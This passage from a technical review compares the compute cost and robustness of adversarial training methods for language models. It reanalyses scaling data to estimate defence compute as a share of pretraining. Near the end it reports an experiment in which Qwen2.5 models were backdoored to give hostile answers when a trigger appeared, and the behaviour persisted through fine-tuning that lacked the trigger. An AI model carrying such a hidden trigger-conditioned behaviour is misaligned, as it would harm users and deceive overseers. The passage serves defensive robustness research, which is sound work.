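Reducing the compute needed for the update saves more than using a smaller attack model. In Zhao and Bagchi's vision experiments, by contrast, updating fewer weights saved little time with PGD-7. Here, the attack starts at the fifth layer and the correction is in the middle of the network, so neither gradient has to pass through all the layers.

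The method needs 29.6% less compute per step than LAT, averaged over the three models. Measured times fell by 31.8% on Pythia-1.4B but only 12.7% on Qwen2.5-3B, where fixed overheads matter more. Peak memory fell by 57% and 74%, which may be the greater benefit for someone with a single graphics card.

The compute savings come with lower robustness, as attack success rises from 2% to 15% on Llama and from 14% to 33% on Pythia. He and colleagues tested on only 100 texts with a fairly short attack, so stronger attacks would probably succeed more often against all of these models. Their compute figures are per training example, so they don't show which method needs the least total compute to reach a given level of robustness.

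### Defence compute as a share of pretraining

Canale measured that total by reanalysing data that Howe and colleagues published on Pythia, a family of language models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Howe and colleagues turned eight of these models, with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights, into classifiers and trained them adversarially in rounds. In each round, they attacked 200 training texts with a token search, then trained the model for one epoch on 1,000 texts, some clean and some attacked.

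Canale fixed his analysis and decision rule in advance, before looking at any results. For each model, he added up the compute of all rounds, including the search for attacks, until a stronger version of the attack succeeded on at most 10% of 500 test texts. The model also had to stay below 10% at the next test, and its clean accuracy had to remain within two points of its starting value. He then fitted a power law to the compute B and the number of weights N:

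$$B(N)=a\,N^{\alpha}$$

On the main task, spam detection, α was 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. At that value, the largest model, which has about 340 times as many weights as the smallest, needs roughly 33 times as much compute to become robust. Its pretraining took 340 times as much, so the compute needed for robustness, as a share of pretraining compute, falls as N^−0.40, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

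The number of training examples needed to reach the target falls with model size as N^−0.42, but total compute still rises because each example takes more compute in a larger model.

| Task | Exponent α | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

All four exponents are below 1, the value at which the share would stay constant. On WordLength, the evidence was too weak to meet Canale's rule after he corrected for multiple comparisons. Changing the target on the spam task to 5% gave an exponent of 0.58, and changing it to 20% gave 0.47.

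The main weakness is that the training recipe changed with model size. Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for only five, and the attacks used in training grew stronger more slowly over the longer runs. This probably inflated the compute that small models needed, which would make α too low. The four smallest models shared a recipe, but fitting only those gives an exponent of 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to support a conclusion. The spam task also had only two runs per size, and the curve may steepen for larger models, so extrapolating it to models with hundreds of billions of weights would be unreliable.

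The share also depends on the length of pretraining. If a model of the same size trained on ten times as many tokens and needed the same amount of defence compute, its share would be a tenth as large. The figures of 0.3% and 0.03% therefore apply to Pythia, and the exponents are more likely to carry over to other model families.

These figures assume training on the kind of attack used in the test. When Howe and colleagues trained with random token changes instead, no model of any size got below 10% against the gradient-guided attack, and the best ended between 15% and 35%. Canale found the same dependence in his own experiment on hidden behaviour. He trained five Qwen2.5 models to give a hostile answer whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt, then tried to remove this behaviour with fine-tuning. When half of the training prompts contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough.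 When none did, the behaviour survived in four of the five models. A small amount of compute can remove a known weakness, but it may not protect against attacks the defender hasn't thought of.

### Fine-tuning or adversarial pretraining

Neither Canale nor He and colleagues compare adversarial fine-tuning with adversarial training during pretraining. All of their models had finished ordinary pretraining first, so the results show how little compute it takes to reach a target from a standard checkpoint, but not whether a language model trained against attacks from the start would be more robust or resist a wider range of attacks.

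Such a comparison would take a lot of compute. According to the formulas of He and colleagues, a LAT step on Pythia-1.4B takes about seven times as much compute as an ordinary training step, so using LAT throughout pretraining would add roughly 600%, whereas the fine-tuning that Canale analysed added 0.3% or less. Token search would add far more. AdvXL and ΔCLIP made adversarial pretraining practical for images by shrinking the images and using few attack steps. Training on shorter texts with one or two latent attack steps might do the same for language models.

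ΔCLIP is still the closest thing to a direct comparison for models of this kind. Its adversarially pretrained encoder beat adversarial fine-tuning by a wide margin, but it also used different data, a larger network and hundreds of times as much adversarial compute.
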